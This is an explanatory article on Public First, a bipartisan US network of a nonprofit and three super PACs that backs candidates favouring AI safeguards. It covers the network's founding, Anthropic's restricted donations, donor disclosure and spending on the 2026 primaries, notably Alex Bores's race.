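# Public First and its super PACs: the political network backing US candidates who favour AI safeguards

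## What is Public First, and why was it founded?

Public First is a bipartisan US political network that raises and spends money to elect candidates who favour rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, founded it in November 2025. They wanted to oppose Leading the Future, a larger group of super PACs that favours light regulation and a single national AI standard. Public First Action, a nonprofit, does the network's policy advocacy. Three super PACs do its election work: Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC may support either. The network's largest known donor is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

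### The rules on election money

Super PACs emerged in 2010 from two court rulings rather than an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. In January, the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations and unions may spend their own money on election advertising. Two months later, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government may not limit contributions to committees that only spend independently of candidates.

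A super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects and publishes campaign finance reports, says in *Registering as a Super PAC* that a super PAC may not pass that money to federal candidates in cash, in kind or through advertising coordinated with their campaigns. Most of the money goes on independent expenditures, which the FEC's *Making independent expenditures as a political party committee* defines as communications that expressly urge the election or defeat of an identified federal candidate, without coordination with any candidate or party. An advertisement that ends "vote for Smith" qualifies, but one that praises Smith's record and asks viewers to thank her generally does not.

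Public First Action falls under different laws because it is a 501(c)(4), or "social welfare", organisation. Such a group may lobby without limit and do some campaign work, but campaigning cannot be its primary activity. Chung (2025) notes in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* that no fixed percentage determines when campaigning becomes primary. The tax authorities weigh the facts of each case, including staff and volunteer time as well as money. They proposed clearer rules in 2013 but never completed them, and Congress has since denied them the funds to write new ones.

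A super PAC has to name its donors to the FEC, while a 501(c)(4) generally does not have to name its donors to the public. If a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC names the nonprofit in its report, but the nonprofit's own donors can remain undisclosed. This kind of political spending is commonly called "dark money".

### Leading the Future and the crypto precedent

Leading the Future launched before Public First, in August 2025, with more than $100 million. Its backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*, an openly hostile account of the launch. The group's stated purpose was to "elect pro-innovation candidates at scale". Four people have given $75 million of the about $81 million it has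 raised, according to filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million between them, half in August 2025 and half the following February, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million in September 2025.

The founders of Leading the Future copied a method that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 through Fairshake, a network of super PACs. Fairshake spent about $10 million to defeat Katie Porter, a California Democrat, in a Senate primary. Its Republican arm spent some $40 million in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, lost his seat. Few voters in either state would have learned from the advertisements that crypto was the issue. Daniel Eth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, an essay by a commentator who supports AI regulation, explains that the advertisements discuss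 whatever voters already care about, such as inflation or health care, because they are meant to show other politicians that opposing the industry is risky and siding with it is safe. Neither loss proves that Fairshake's money decided the race, since both candidates faced strong opponents and Ohio had been moving towards the Republicans, but the method can work as long as legislators suspect that it did.

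The two efforts share people as well as tactics. Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with the Republican consultant Zac Moffatt, had been Fairshake's chief spokesman. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes further ties through Targeted Victory, the consulting firm Moffatt founded.

In October 2025 the network added a nonprofit, Build American AI, to run issue ads calling for federal instead of state regulation, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported. By November it had also chosen its first electoral target, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and congressional candidate who had sponsored an AI safety bill.

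### The founding of Public First

According to Gizmodo, which cites a *New York Times* report, AI safety activists, Anthropic employees of all ranks, and donors with loose ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good, had been discussing a response for some time. In late November 2025 Carson and Stewart announced plans for separate Republican and Democratic super PACs, a nonprofit to advocate for AI policy, and a budget of $50 million. In their press release, quoted in Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*, they promised to support candidates who would stand up to "those who aim to buy their way out of sensible AI regulation". The committees then registered with the FEC, and Public First PAC did so on 12 December.

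Both founders were already working on AI policy. Carson served two terms in the House in the early 2000s, later held senior posts in the Army and the Pentagon, and became president of the University of Tulsa. When he started Public First, he was also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group that recommends tighter export controls on advanced chips and customer identity checks by American cloud providers. The group's agenda overlaps with the network's, but it does not appear to be part of the network. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile by the same critical tracker, lists Public First Action as the only organisation affiliated with the three super PACs.

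Stewart, a former Air Force pilot, represented Utah in the House for ten years and sat on its Intelligence Committee. In October 2025, weeks before Public First launched, he became chair of a new AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump (*AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team*, 2025). The team's brief covered American leadership in AI, transparency and the protection of families. Stewart's position there gave Public First a Republican founder in good standing with the president's movement while the White House was pressing for fewer state AI laws.

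### How the network is built

Public First and Leading the Future have nearly the same set of parts.

| Part | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Public First Action | Build American AI |
| Central super PAC | Public First PAC | Leading the Future |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Jobs and Democracy PAC (led by Carson) | Think Big |
| Super PAC for Republicans | Defending Our Values PAC (led by Stewart) | American Mission |
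| Super PAC for supporters of data centres | none | Building the Future |

In both networks, the PACs focused on a single party buy the advertising. According to Citation Needed, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC made essentially all of Public First's independent expenditures, while Public First PAC has raised money but bought no advertising in its own name.

The founders have not published a reason for splitting the work by party, but the split has two apparent practical advantages. The first is with voters. Federal law requires super PACs to put their names on their advertisements, and a Republican primary voter who looks up Defending Our Values PAC will find a committee that is led by a Republican congressman and supports Republicans. If a single committee had paid for everything, any rival could point out that it was also spending millions on Democrats. The split also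 gives donors who would never fund the other party a committee they can support. Citation Needed similarly describes the split at Leading the Future as a way to support friendly candidates in both parties at once.

Public First Action is the parent nonprofit of its network and passes money to the super PACs, while Build American AI is a super PAC's nonprofit offshoot that runs issue campaigns. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First Action was the only one of the rival AI nonprofits passing money to super PACs. It criticised the practice because it can hide donors whom a super PAC would otherwise have to name.

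### What each side wants

The most precise list of Public First Action's aims comes from its main donor, Anthropic, which named four priorities when it announced a gift to the nonprofit (Anthropic, 2026). The first is to require companies that build frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, to show the public how they manage the risks, though Anthropic wants smaller companies to be exempt. The second is for Congress to pass a strong federal framework for AI, and not to override state AI laws unless it does. The third is to control exports of AI chips so that the United States keeps its lead over authoritarian rivals. The fourth is to focus new regulation on the most immediate grave dangers, which Anthropic takes to be AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

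The founders speak more broadly in public. Carson's launch statement mentioned risks to "our children, jobs, national security, and humanity", and Stewart mentioned children and workers first when the nonprofit reported its fundraising in June 2026. Neither children nor workers are among the four priorities, but both subjects are easier to explain to a voter than a disclosure rule for model developers.

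Leading the Future describes itself as a national operation to keep the United States ahead in AI "innovation, development, and governance". Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) summarises its position as support for a national approach to AI standards and safeguards. Supporters of such an approach usually argue that fifty sets of state rules would slow American developers, especially small ones, and let the strictest state set policy for the country. Citation Needed instead describes the programme as a way to replace strong state protections on matters such as liability with a weaker federal law.

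Both networks therefore ask Congress for a national law, but they disagree about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. Public First would accept preemption in exchange for federal safeguards stronger than the states' own. Leading the Future wants a uniform rule for its own sake. Until Congress acts, Public First wants the state laws to stay in force, and it would consider a weak federal bill worse than none.

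### The theory of a counter-fund

Fairshake's success depended on having no opponent. Legislators who angered the crypto industry could expect millions of dollars in attack ads, with no comparable support from crypto's critics. Carson and Stewart wanted sponsors of AI bills to be able to expect help if they were attacked. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) quotes Carson as promising that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

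Such a fund might not need to match its opponent's spending. Eth, writing just after the launch, argued that political money has diminishing returns because the first advertisements introduce an unknown candidate, while later ones mostly reach people who have already seen the message. A network with half the money could then have well over half the effect. Eth also expected Public First's existence to surprise politicians more than its size would suggest, because they had always assumed that AI companies might spend on elections but had not expected anyone to spend against them.

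But diminishing returns help the smaller fund only while it can choose its races. If it promises to protect every ally, it lets the opponent choose them, and the opponent can attack in several places at once or spend heavily in one expensive media market. The smaller fund must then either spend heavily on a single candidate or break its promise.

The argument also rests on public opinion. Anthropic cited polling in which 69% of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and Eth found the same leaning among voters of both parties. Fairshake could ignore such broad agreement because it has little effect when people vote on other issues. Public First therefore has a reason to talk about AI that its opponent lacks, since the side with the more popular position needs less money if people vote on the issue. In February 2026 Public First Action called on candidates to declare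 their positions and said it wanted AI policy to become a standard campaign topic, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

Eth also predicted that Leading the Future would weaken itself by taking on fights in which Public First had no stake, such as local opposition to data centres. This has partly happened. Leading the Future's new arm for candidates who support data centres, Building the Future, began to advertise in October 2026. It has spent about $2.5 million of the network's $37.6 million, a small share.

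Campaign finance reformers reject the idea that a second fund makes the first less harmful. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz's founders among a group of donors that has put more than $180 million into the midterms, and argues that spending on this scale drowns out ordinary voters whichever company it comes from. On this view, a legislator whom Public First defends against one set of AI investors becomes indebted to another. Anthropic replies that the rules it supports would increase scrutiny of companies like itself.

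## Who funds Public First, and how much of that is disclosed?

By its own account, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, and Anthropic gave it another $20 million in July. The source of less than half of that money is publicly known. Anthropic has announced gifts totalling $40 million, and a small group of individuals gave about $4.3 million directly to the three super PACs, most of it from Anthropic employees. The donors of the remaining $55 million or more have not been publicly identified.

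### Fundraising totals

The nonprofit's figures come from its own leaders, while the super PACs must report their income to the FEC. In February 2026, Carson told the *New York Times* that his group had raised nearly $50 million, about the budget he and Stewart announced at launch. A spokesperson later did not say whether Carson meant money in the nonprofit or the super PACs, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

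In April Carson said the nonprofit had more than $50 million in cash. The three super PACs had about $2.8 million between them at the end of March, according to the FEC reports summarised in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. If Carson's figure was right, nearly all of the network's money was held by the nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors.

On 30 June the group announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Axios reported that its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's super PACs. During those ten days Alex Bores, the candidate the network had spent most on, lost the New York primary of 23 June. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million, which would mean that other donors had given about $60 million. Anthropic's second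 gift then took the total past $100 million, if the group's figures are correct.

### Anthropic's two gifts

Anthropic announced the first $20 million on 12 February 2026. It argued that AI was improving so fast that policy decisions in the next few years would affect nearly every part of public life. It also argued that "vast resources" had gone to political groups opposed to regulation. It said the money would support public education about AI, promote safeguards and help keep the United States ahead.

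When Anthropic (2026) announced the second $20 million on 21 July, it said the case had grown stronger. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had concluded that transparency rules alone were no longer enough. It now wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine companies that broke the rules, and slow or block the release of models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe.

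In July Anthropic also said that Public First Action may not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The company had not mentioned this condition in its February announcement. It had written only that the nonprofit would work with Republicans, Democrats and Independents who shared its priorities, which left open whether the money could go to campaigns.

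Most reporters assumed that Anthropic's $20 million was for campaigns. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) said the company would spend it "to back U.S. political candidates", and attributed this to a company statement that contains no such promise. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) made the same claim, and Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) wrongly called the recipient a super PAC. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) came closer to the company's description. The mistake was easy to make because the group was then preparing advertisements that praised candidates.

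The condition became public in mid-April, two months after the first gift, and only after Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the law on federal contractors. A spokesperson replied that the company had barred the use of its donation to influence federal elections. Transformer had assumed otherwise, as had earlier reports, which neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected.

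That law forbids companies with federal contracts to contribute to parties, political committees or candidates for federal office. Anthropic won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Before the first gift, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole banning federal contractors* described how a contractor might avoid the ban by routing money to a super PAC through a 501(c)(4). Craig Holman of the watchdog group Public Citizen told the newspaper that earmarking money for a super PAC this way would still be illegal, but that the FEC rarely acts on such cases. Carson would not rule out taking Anthropic's money. Anthropic did not cite the contractor ban when it explained its restriction, but the restriction helps the company comply with the ban.

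The condition Anthropic described in July is also broader than the one its spokesperson described in April, which covered only federal elections. The July wording bars the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on a governor's race, which the April wording did not clearly do. This matters because the politicians the group promoted in February included Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee. Anthropic has presented the July version as applying to both gifts.

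Some coverage continued to treat the company as an election spender. In June, Fortune (2026) wrote that "two AI companies" had spent $27 million on the New York primary. By October, Sledge (2026) was distinguishing the company's restricted gifts from its chief executive's personal money in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

### Individual donors

Employees of federal contractors may give their own money to super PACs, and Anthropic's condition does not apply to them. The table lists the largest individual donors, their combined gifts to the three super PACs up to 30 September 2026, and their employers as named in the FEC reports.

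| Donor | Employer | Total given |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $1,004,900 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic (chief executive) | $1,000,000 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $600,000 |
| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Todor Markov | Meta Superintelligence Labs | $100,000 |
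| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | $75,000 |

Anthropic employees gave about $3.4 million of the $4.3 million from named individuals. Smaller gifts came from people at OpenAI, Adobe and elsewhere. Leike leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), and Cohen studies AI policy at Berkeley.

Most of this money arrived within a few days. According to dated entries in Citation Needed, Lofgren, Leike, Joseph and Kravec gave Public First PAC about $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June. On 12 June that committee sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was spending heavily on Bores before the New York primary.

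Voters in that primary could not have known about these donors from the committee's reports to the FEC. Amodei gave his $1 million on 4 May, but the filing that revealed it came out on 15 July, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported. The primary had ended three weeks earlier.

### Tracing the super PACs' money

Adding up the three super PACs' reported income counts some money twice, because Public First PAC passes most of what it receives to the other two. The table separates the sources, in millions of dollars, up to 30 September 2026. It draws on Transformer's campaign finance tracker, which is compiled from FEC data, including *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

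| Super PAC | Reported total | From Public First Action | From Public First PAC | From named individuals | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First PAC | 4.91 | 1.00 | – | 3.91 | 0.00 |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | 20.74 | 15.40 | 4.05 | 0.24 | 1.05 |
| Defending Our Values PAC | 8.41 | 7.94 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| All three | 34.06 | 24.34 | 4.35 | 4.31 | 1.06 |

The reported totals add up to $34.06 million, including $4.35 million that Public First PAC sent to the other two committees. The remaining $29.7 million came from outside the three committees, and Public First Action supplied $24.3 million of it, or 82%. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, worked separately from the FEC filings and found the same three sums from the nonprofit.

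About $1 million of Jobs and Democracy PAC's income is not attributed to any listed donor. Some of it may be refunds rather than donations. In its *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), the committee told the FEC in August that it had recorded a refund from an advertising firm as income. If refunds explain the whole gap, the nonprofit's share of donations rises to about 85%.

Two $1 million gifts to Public First PAC show how the route money takes affects what is disclosed. Public First Action, the nonprofit, gave the first on 24 February, and during the first quarter the PAC sent $740,000 to the Democratic committee and $300,000 to the Republican one. A reader can trace the money from either committee's report back to Public First PAC and then to the nonprofit, but no further. Amodei gave the other $1 million to Public First PAC, which transferred about $3.3 million to Jobs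 and Democracy PAC that quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Tracing that money back in the same two steps leads to a named person with a listed employer.

These sums run only to 30 September. Committees' reports on the last weeks of the campaign came out on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026). They may raise the totals, but probably not by much. By 1 December the two partisan committees had reported about $26.4 million of independent expenditures for the whole election, less than the $29.2 million they had taken in by the end of September.

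### Secrecy about donors

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its leading AI policy issue, but it does not name the people who pay for most of the network's election advertising. Transformer made this criticism in April, when the nonprofit had sent the super PACs $5.5 million. The total has since more than quadrupled. If Public First Action has kept to Anthropic's condition, none of that money came from Anthropic, so all of it came from donors the public cannot identify.

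Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, criticises the design of such networks in general. In Citation Needed's *Networks*, she describes groups of committees that move money among themselves in ways that hide its source. Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure rules for the same reason.

Public First compares poorly with its rival, Leading the Future, on disclosure. Leading the Future's central super PAC takes money directly from donors and names them, so only the backers of its nonprofit may remain unknown. Transformer found limits to this openness. OpenAI's president and his wife give personally, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms. Perplexity, a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a technically separate company.

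Public First Action told Transformer that, as a general policy, it does not comment on its donors. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, responded to the wider criticism by saying the group was amplifying public demand for safeguards in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". Cohen, then the largest individual donor to the super PACs, said that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". He had given openly himself to counter the AI industry's political spending.

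Cohen is right about the practice, and Transformer accepts that it is common in Washington. It also accepts that disclosure by AI companies is meant to reveal dangerous systems, while disclosure by donors is meant to prevent corruption. A person can consistently care more about the first. But none of this is a reason to keep the names from voters. The secrecy also hurts the network itself. If most of the unnamed donors are private citizens who worry about AI, publishing the list would be the easiest way to show that Public First does not depend on one company.

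### Does the restriction on Anthropic's money matter?

Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic's gifts as part of an open effort by AI donors to elect friendly candidates, and Citation Needed describes the network as "funded chiefly" by the company. Neither description fits the condition on the gifts, taken literally. But both could be justified on the grounds that a nonprofit that needs to pay for both education and elections can spend Anthropic's money on education and move its other donors' money to elections.

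Tax law could strengthen this effect. Transformer notes that people usually interpret the limit on campaigning by a 501(c)(4) as less than half of its spending. On that reading, a nonprofit that gives $24.3 million to super PACs must spend more than $24.3 million on other work. Anthropic's $40 million alone would cover that.

The group's own figures suggest that it may not have needed Anthropic's help. Other donors had given about $60 million by the end of June, and the $24.3 million that Public First Action sent to the super PACs is about 40% of that. It could have sent the same amount without Anthropic's money and kept it below half of its spending, provided it spent the rest on other work. It also passed on well under half of what the other donors had given, which suggests that it was not short of election money. This evidence is weak, because the $60 million figure comes from the group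 itself and some of the other donors may also have set conditions.

Anthropic replies that it gave exclusively to support education and policy work. But that work can come close to campaigning. Transformer describes an advertisement that told viewers "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. Because it did not tell anyone how to vote, it did not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules. Anthropic's announcements do not define what the company means by influencing an election, so it is unclear whether its money could pay for such an advertisement.

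Transformer argued that the restriction left the network weaker than it looked, nearly the opposite of what critics who see the gifts as election money concluded. It also argued that Public First had gained from the misunderstanding. While reporters believed that a rich AI company was paying for campaigns, other donors had more reason to join, and politicians could support regulation with less fear of attack. The network had little incentive to correct the reports, because looking large helped it reassure legislators.

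### Anthropic's interest in the rules

White reports that critics also accuse Anthropic of supporting policies that would help its business. Campaign Legal Center places the company in a small group of firms and investors with an obvious stake in how governments regulate AI. It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are each worth close to $1 trillion and are preparing to go public.

Anthropic denied in February that the policies were for its own benefit as a developer, saying they would bring it more scrutiny. Its exemption for smaller developers also weakens the usual objection that large firms welcome expensive rules because small competitors cannot afford to follow them. The proposals it added in July could constrain Anthropic further. A government with the power to block dangerous models could use it against Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable, and independent evaluators could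 contradict the company's safety claims.

Other parts of the July programme fit the critics' account better. Anthropic wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, which would slow its Chinese competitors. It also wants action against distillation attacks, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's without permission. Anthropic defends both as ways to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states, but curbing distillation would also protect its product.

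## Which candidates did Public First back, and how did it spend?

By 1 December 2026, Public First's two partisan super PACs had reported $26.4 million in independent expenditures on 16 federal candidates. They spent $15 million of that, or 57%, on Alex Bores, who lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. They spent the other $11.3 million on 15 candidates, with about 70% of it coming from the Republican committee. The $26.4 million excludes separate advertisements by the nonprofit, Public First Action, praising politicians for their work on AI.

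### The candidates

The amounts below, in millions of dollars, come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which adds up the committees' reports to the FEC.

| Candidate | Party | Seat | For or against | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | Democrat | New York 12th | For | 15.03 |
| Valerie Foushee | Democrat | North Carolina 4th | For | 1.62 |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Texas 35th | For | 1.49 |
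| Celeste Maloy | Republican | Utah 3rd | For | 1.00 |
| Rhett Marques | Republican | Alabama 2nd | For | 0.96 |
| Alex Mealer | Republican | Texas 9th | For | 0.90 |
| Scott Singer | Republican | Florida 25th | For | 0.86 |
| Kevin Hern | Republican | Oklahoma, Senate | For | 0.81 |
| John Cowan | Republican | Georgia, House | For | 0.76 |
| Daniel Franzese | Republican | Florida 25th | Against | 0.74 |
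| Gabe Evans | Republican | Colorado 8th | Against | 0.60 |
| Brian Poindexter | Democrat | Ohio 7th | For | 0.57 |
| Colin Allred | Democrat | Texas 33rd | For | 0.40 |
| Bob Brooks | Democrat | Pennsylvania 7th | For | 0.26 |
| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Nebraska, Senate | For | 0.26 |
| Briscoe Cain | Republican | Texas 9th | Against | 0.10 |

Neither committee reported spending against a Democrat. Defending Our Values PAC opposed two Republicans, Franzese and Cain, who were running against candidates it supported. Including its spending against them, the PAC spent $1.6 million on one House seat in Florida and $1 million on one in Texas.

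Public First's network, like Leading the Future, spent most of its money on primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, and fewer people vote in it than in the general election, so each dollar can reach a larger share of voters.

Two of the Texans, De La Cruz and Allred, did not win outright in March and went to runoffs on 26 May. Defending Our Values PAC had spent almost $480,000 on De La Cruz before the first round, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and roughly tripled that sum by June.

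The table omits one prominent ally, Scott Wiener, a California legislator who wrote some of his state's AI bills and was running for Nancy Pelosi's House seat in San Francisco. The Information reported that Public First had given money to support him. Some of this help was indirect. Mission Local (2026) found that Public First Action had given $500,000 to Abundant Future PAC, a committee funded by technology investors, which had spent $764,000 against Wiener's rival Saikat Chakrabarti. Federal reports list such spending under Abundant Future's name. Press counts in late October put Public First's support for Wiener at $3.5 million, but Transformer's pages for the two partisan committees list nothing for him.

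### The primary in New York's 12th District

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had worked for the data analysis company Palantir before entering politics. He co-sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. The governor signed it in December 2025. By then Bores was running for the Manhattan seat of Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary would in effect choose its next representative.

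Leading the Future made Bores its first target because of the bill. In an early advertisement quoted by Michigan Public, it warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said the attack was also a warning to other politicians (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

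Public First entered the race in February, putting $450,000 behind Bores when its rival, Leading the Future, had already spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By early March, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million, more than three times Public First's total of about $600,000.

Each network then released a poll that suited it. Public First Action's poll had Bores in first place with 20%, one point ahead of Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Leading the Future's had Bores at 11% and Lasher at 6%, both well behind Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, which published both polls, reported that a third, commissioned by the candidate George Conway, also had Bores at 11%. Carson said that Bores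 was leading the race after nearly $2 million of attacks, but only the poll from Carson's own group supported that.

By the primary on 23 June, Public First had overtaken Leading the Future in spending on the race. It had spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Supporters of the network had argued at its launch that a counter-fund could succeed without matching its opponent's budget, but Public First outspent its opponent in its most important race.

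The attack ads went beyond AI. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, criticised Bores, a former Palantir employee, over the company's work with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency. NBC News noted that Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work, and that the company's co-founder Joe Lonsdale had supported Leading the Future. Jobs and Democracy PAC answered with an advertisement that began, "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat". Both messages suited Democratic primary voters in Manhattan, including those with no view on AI regulation.

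You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, also spent nearly $2 million on Bores by mid-June, and Guardrails Alliance, a new committee backed by technology workers, added $285,000. Lasher had no large AI donor, but the former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him.

Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, within a few thousand votes, and Schlossberg was a distant third. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) noted that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself, and he supported a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

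Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat, and its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which advocates for AI safety laws, took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the defeat. He argued that Bores had been polling in single digits before the group attacked him, and that the backlash had almost got him elected to Congress. Bores made a similar point in Jenkins (2026), *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, saying that AI, unlike crypto, is a "broad issue" that motivates donors and voters.

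Kovacevich thought both networks had failed. Leading the Future had spent $8 million and still got a congressman who favours AI regulation, while Public First had missed its chance to say it had elected a champion of the cause. His account explains more of the result than Calvin's. If the backlash helped Bores, the $13 million or more that Public First spent on him presumably did too, and Calvin's argument does not separate the two effects. Public First was also spending against a co-sponsor of the law it was defending. A vote for Bores would have rewarded the politician the industry had attacked, but the district was likely to elect a supporter of AI rules either way.

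### Why the counts for Bores differ

The two main trackers give different figures for Public First's largest expense, its spending on Bores. Transformer puts it at $15.03 million and Citation Needed at $13.2 million. Timing does not explain the difference, because long after the primary, Jenkins reported $13 million on 16 August and Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026) reported over $15 million the next day.

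Nearly all of the disagreement between the two trackers concerns Bores. Citation Needed's total of $23.3 million covers 14 candidates and appears to predate the spending on Evans and Poindexter. Without those two and Bores, both trackers show about $10.1 million.

Double counting is one possible cause. Super PACs report large expenditures to the FEC within a day or two and again in their regular reports, and Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that the tracker processes both kinds of report. If its software failed to match some entries, it would count those expenditures twice. Another possible cause is the advertising refund that Jobs and Democracy PAC reported in August. Neither tracker has published an explanation. The share of the network's spending that went to Bores is similar in both, at 57% on Transformer's figures and 56% on Citation Needed's.

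### Choosing the other candidates

In February, Public First Action sent a questionnaire to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. The questions covered transparency, children, jobs, national security, whistleblower protection and how to divide power over AI between the federal government and the states, according to Axios.

After Bores, the network spent the most, $1.62 million, on Valerie Foushee in North Carolina's 4th District. Both were running in primaries for heavily Democratic seats, but Foushee was the incumbent. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent more on her than on the other three Democrats it supported, Poindexter, Allred and Brooks, combined.

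Personal ties played some part in the choice of Celeste Maloy in Utah. Maloy had been Stewart's chief legal counsel in Congress and ran for his seat when he resigned in 2023. In June 2026 the committee that Stewart leads spent nearly $880,000 in one week on advertisements for her primary against Phil Lyman, a former state legislator. Stewart told Deseret News that his group had interviewed her about AI legislation like any other candidate. Maloy had acted as a go-between for state legislators and the administration after the White House blocked a Utah bill that would have required AI companies to disclose risks.

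Lyman criticised Maloy over the money. He said she should have mentioned the committee when she spoke in favour of data centres at a debate, and he dismissed the rule against coordination: "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner." Defending Our Values PAC takes no position on data centres, so Lyman was linking it to a cause it had not adopted, but the attack was easy to make because many voters who dislike data centres would not distinguish between one group funded by AI money and another.

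Some of the network's candidates did not share its aim of keeping state AI laws in force. Mealer told The Texas Tribune that she wanted clear, uniform rules across the country and would help turn President Trump's AI framework into law. That framework asks Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens". Defending Our Values PAC spent $900,000 on her, even though her position was close to Leading the Future's. The positions on De La Cruz's website were closer to the network's, including stricter export controls on chips and better security at AI laboratories.

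In Allred's runoff, as in Manhattan, both candidates wanted AI rules. Allred supported a federal framework that would leave state laws in place. His opponent, Representative Julie Johnson, had urged Congress from the House floor to regulate AI. She also criticised the chatbot on Allred's website, which was built on Anthropic's Claude, saying it had spread misinformation about his record.

Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told the newspaper that AI groups were looking for "kindred spirits" rather than trying to convert opponents. That describes Bores well. Public First seems to have accepted partial agreement from Republicans like Mealer, perhaps because a candidate who openly defied the president on state AI laws would have struggled in a Republican primary.

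### How much the advertisements mentioned AI

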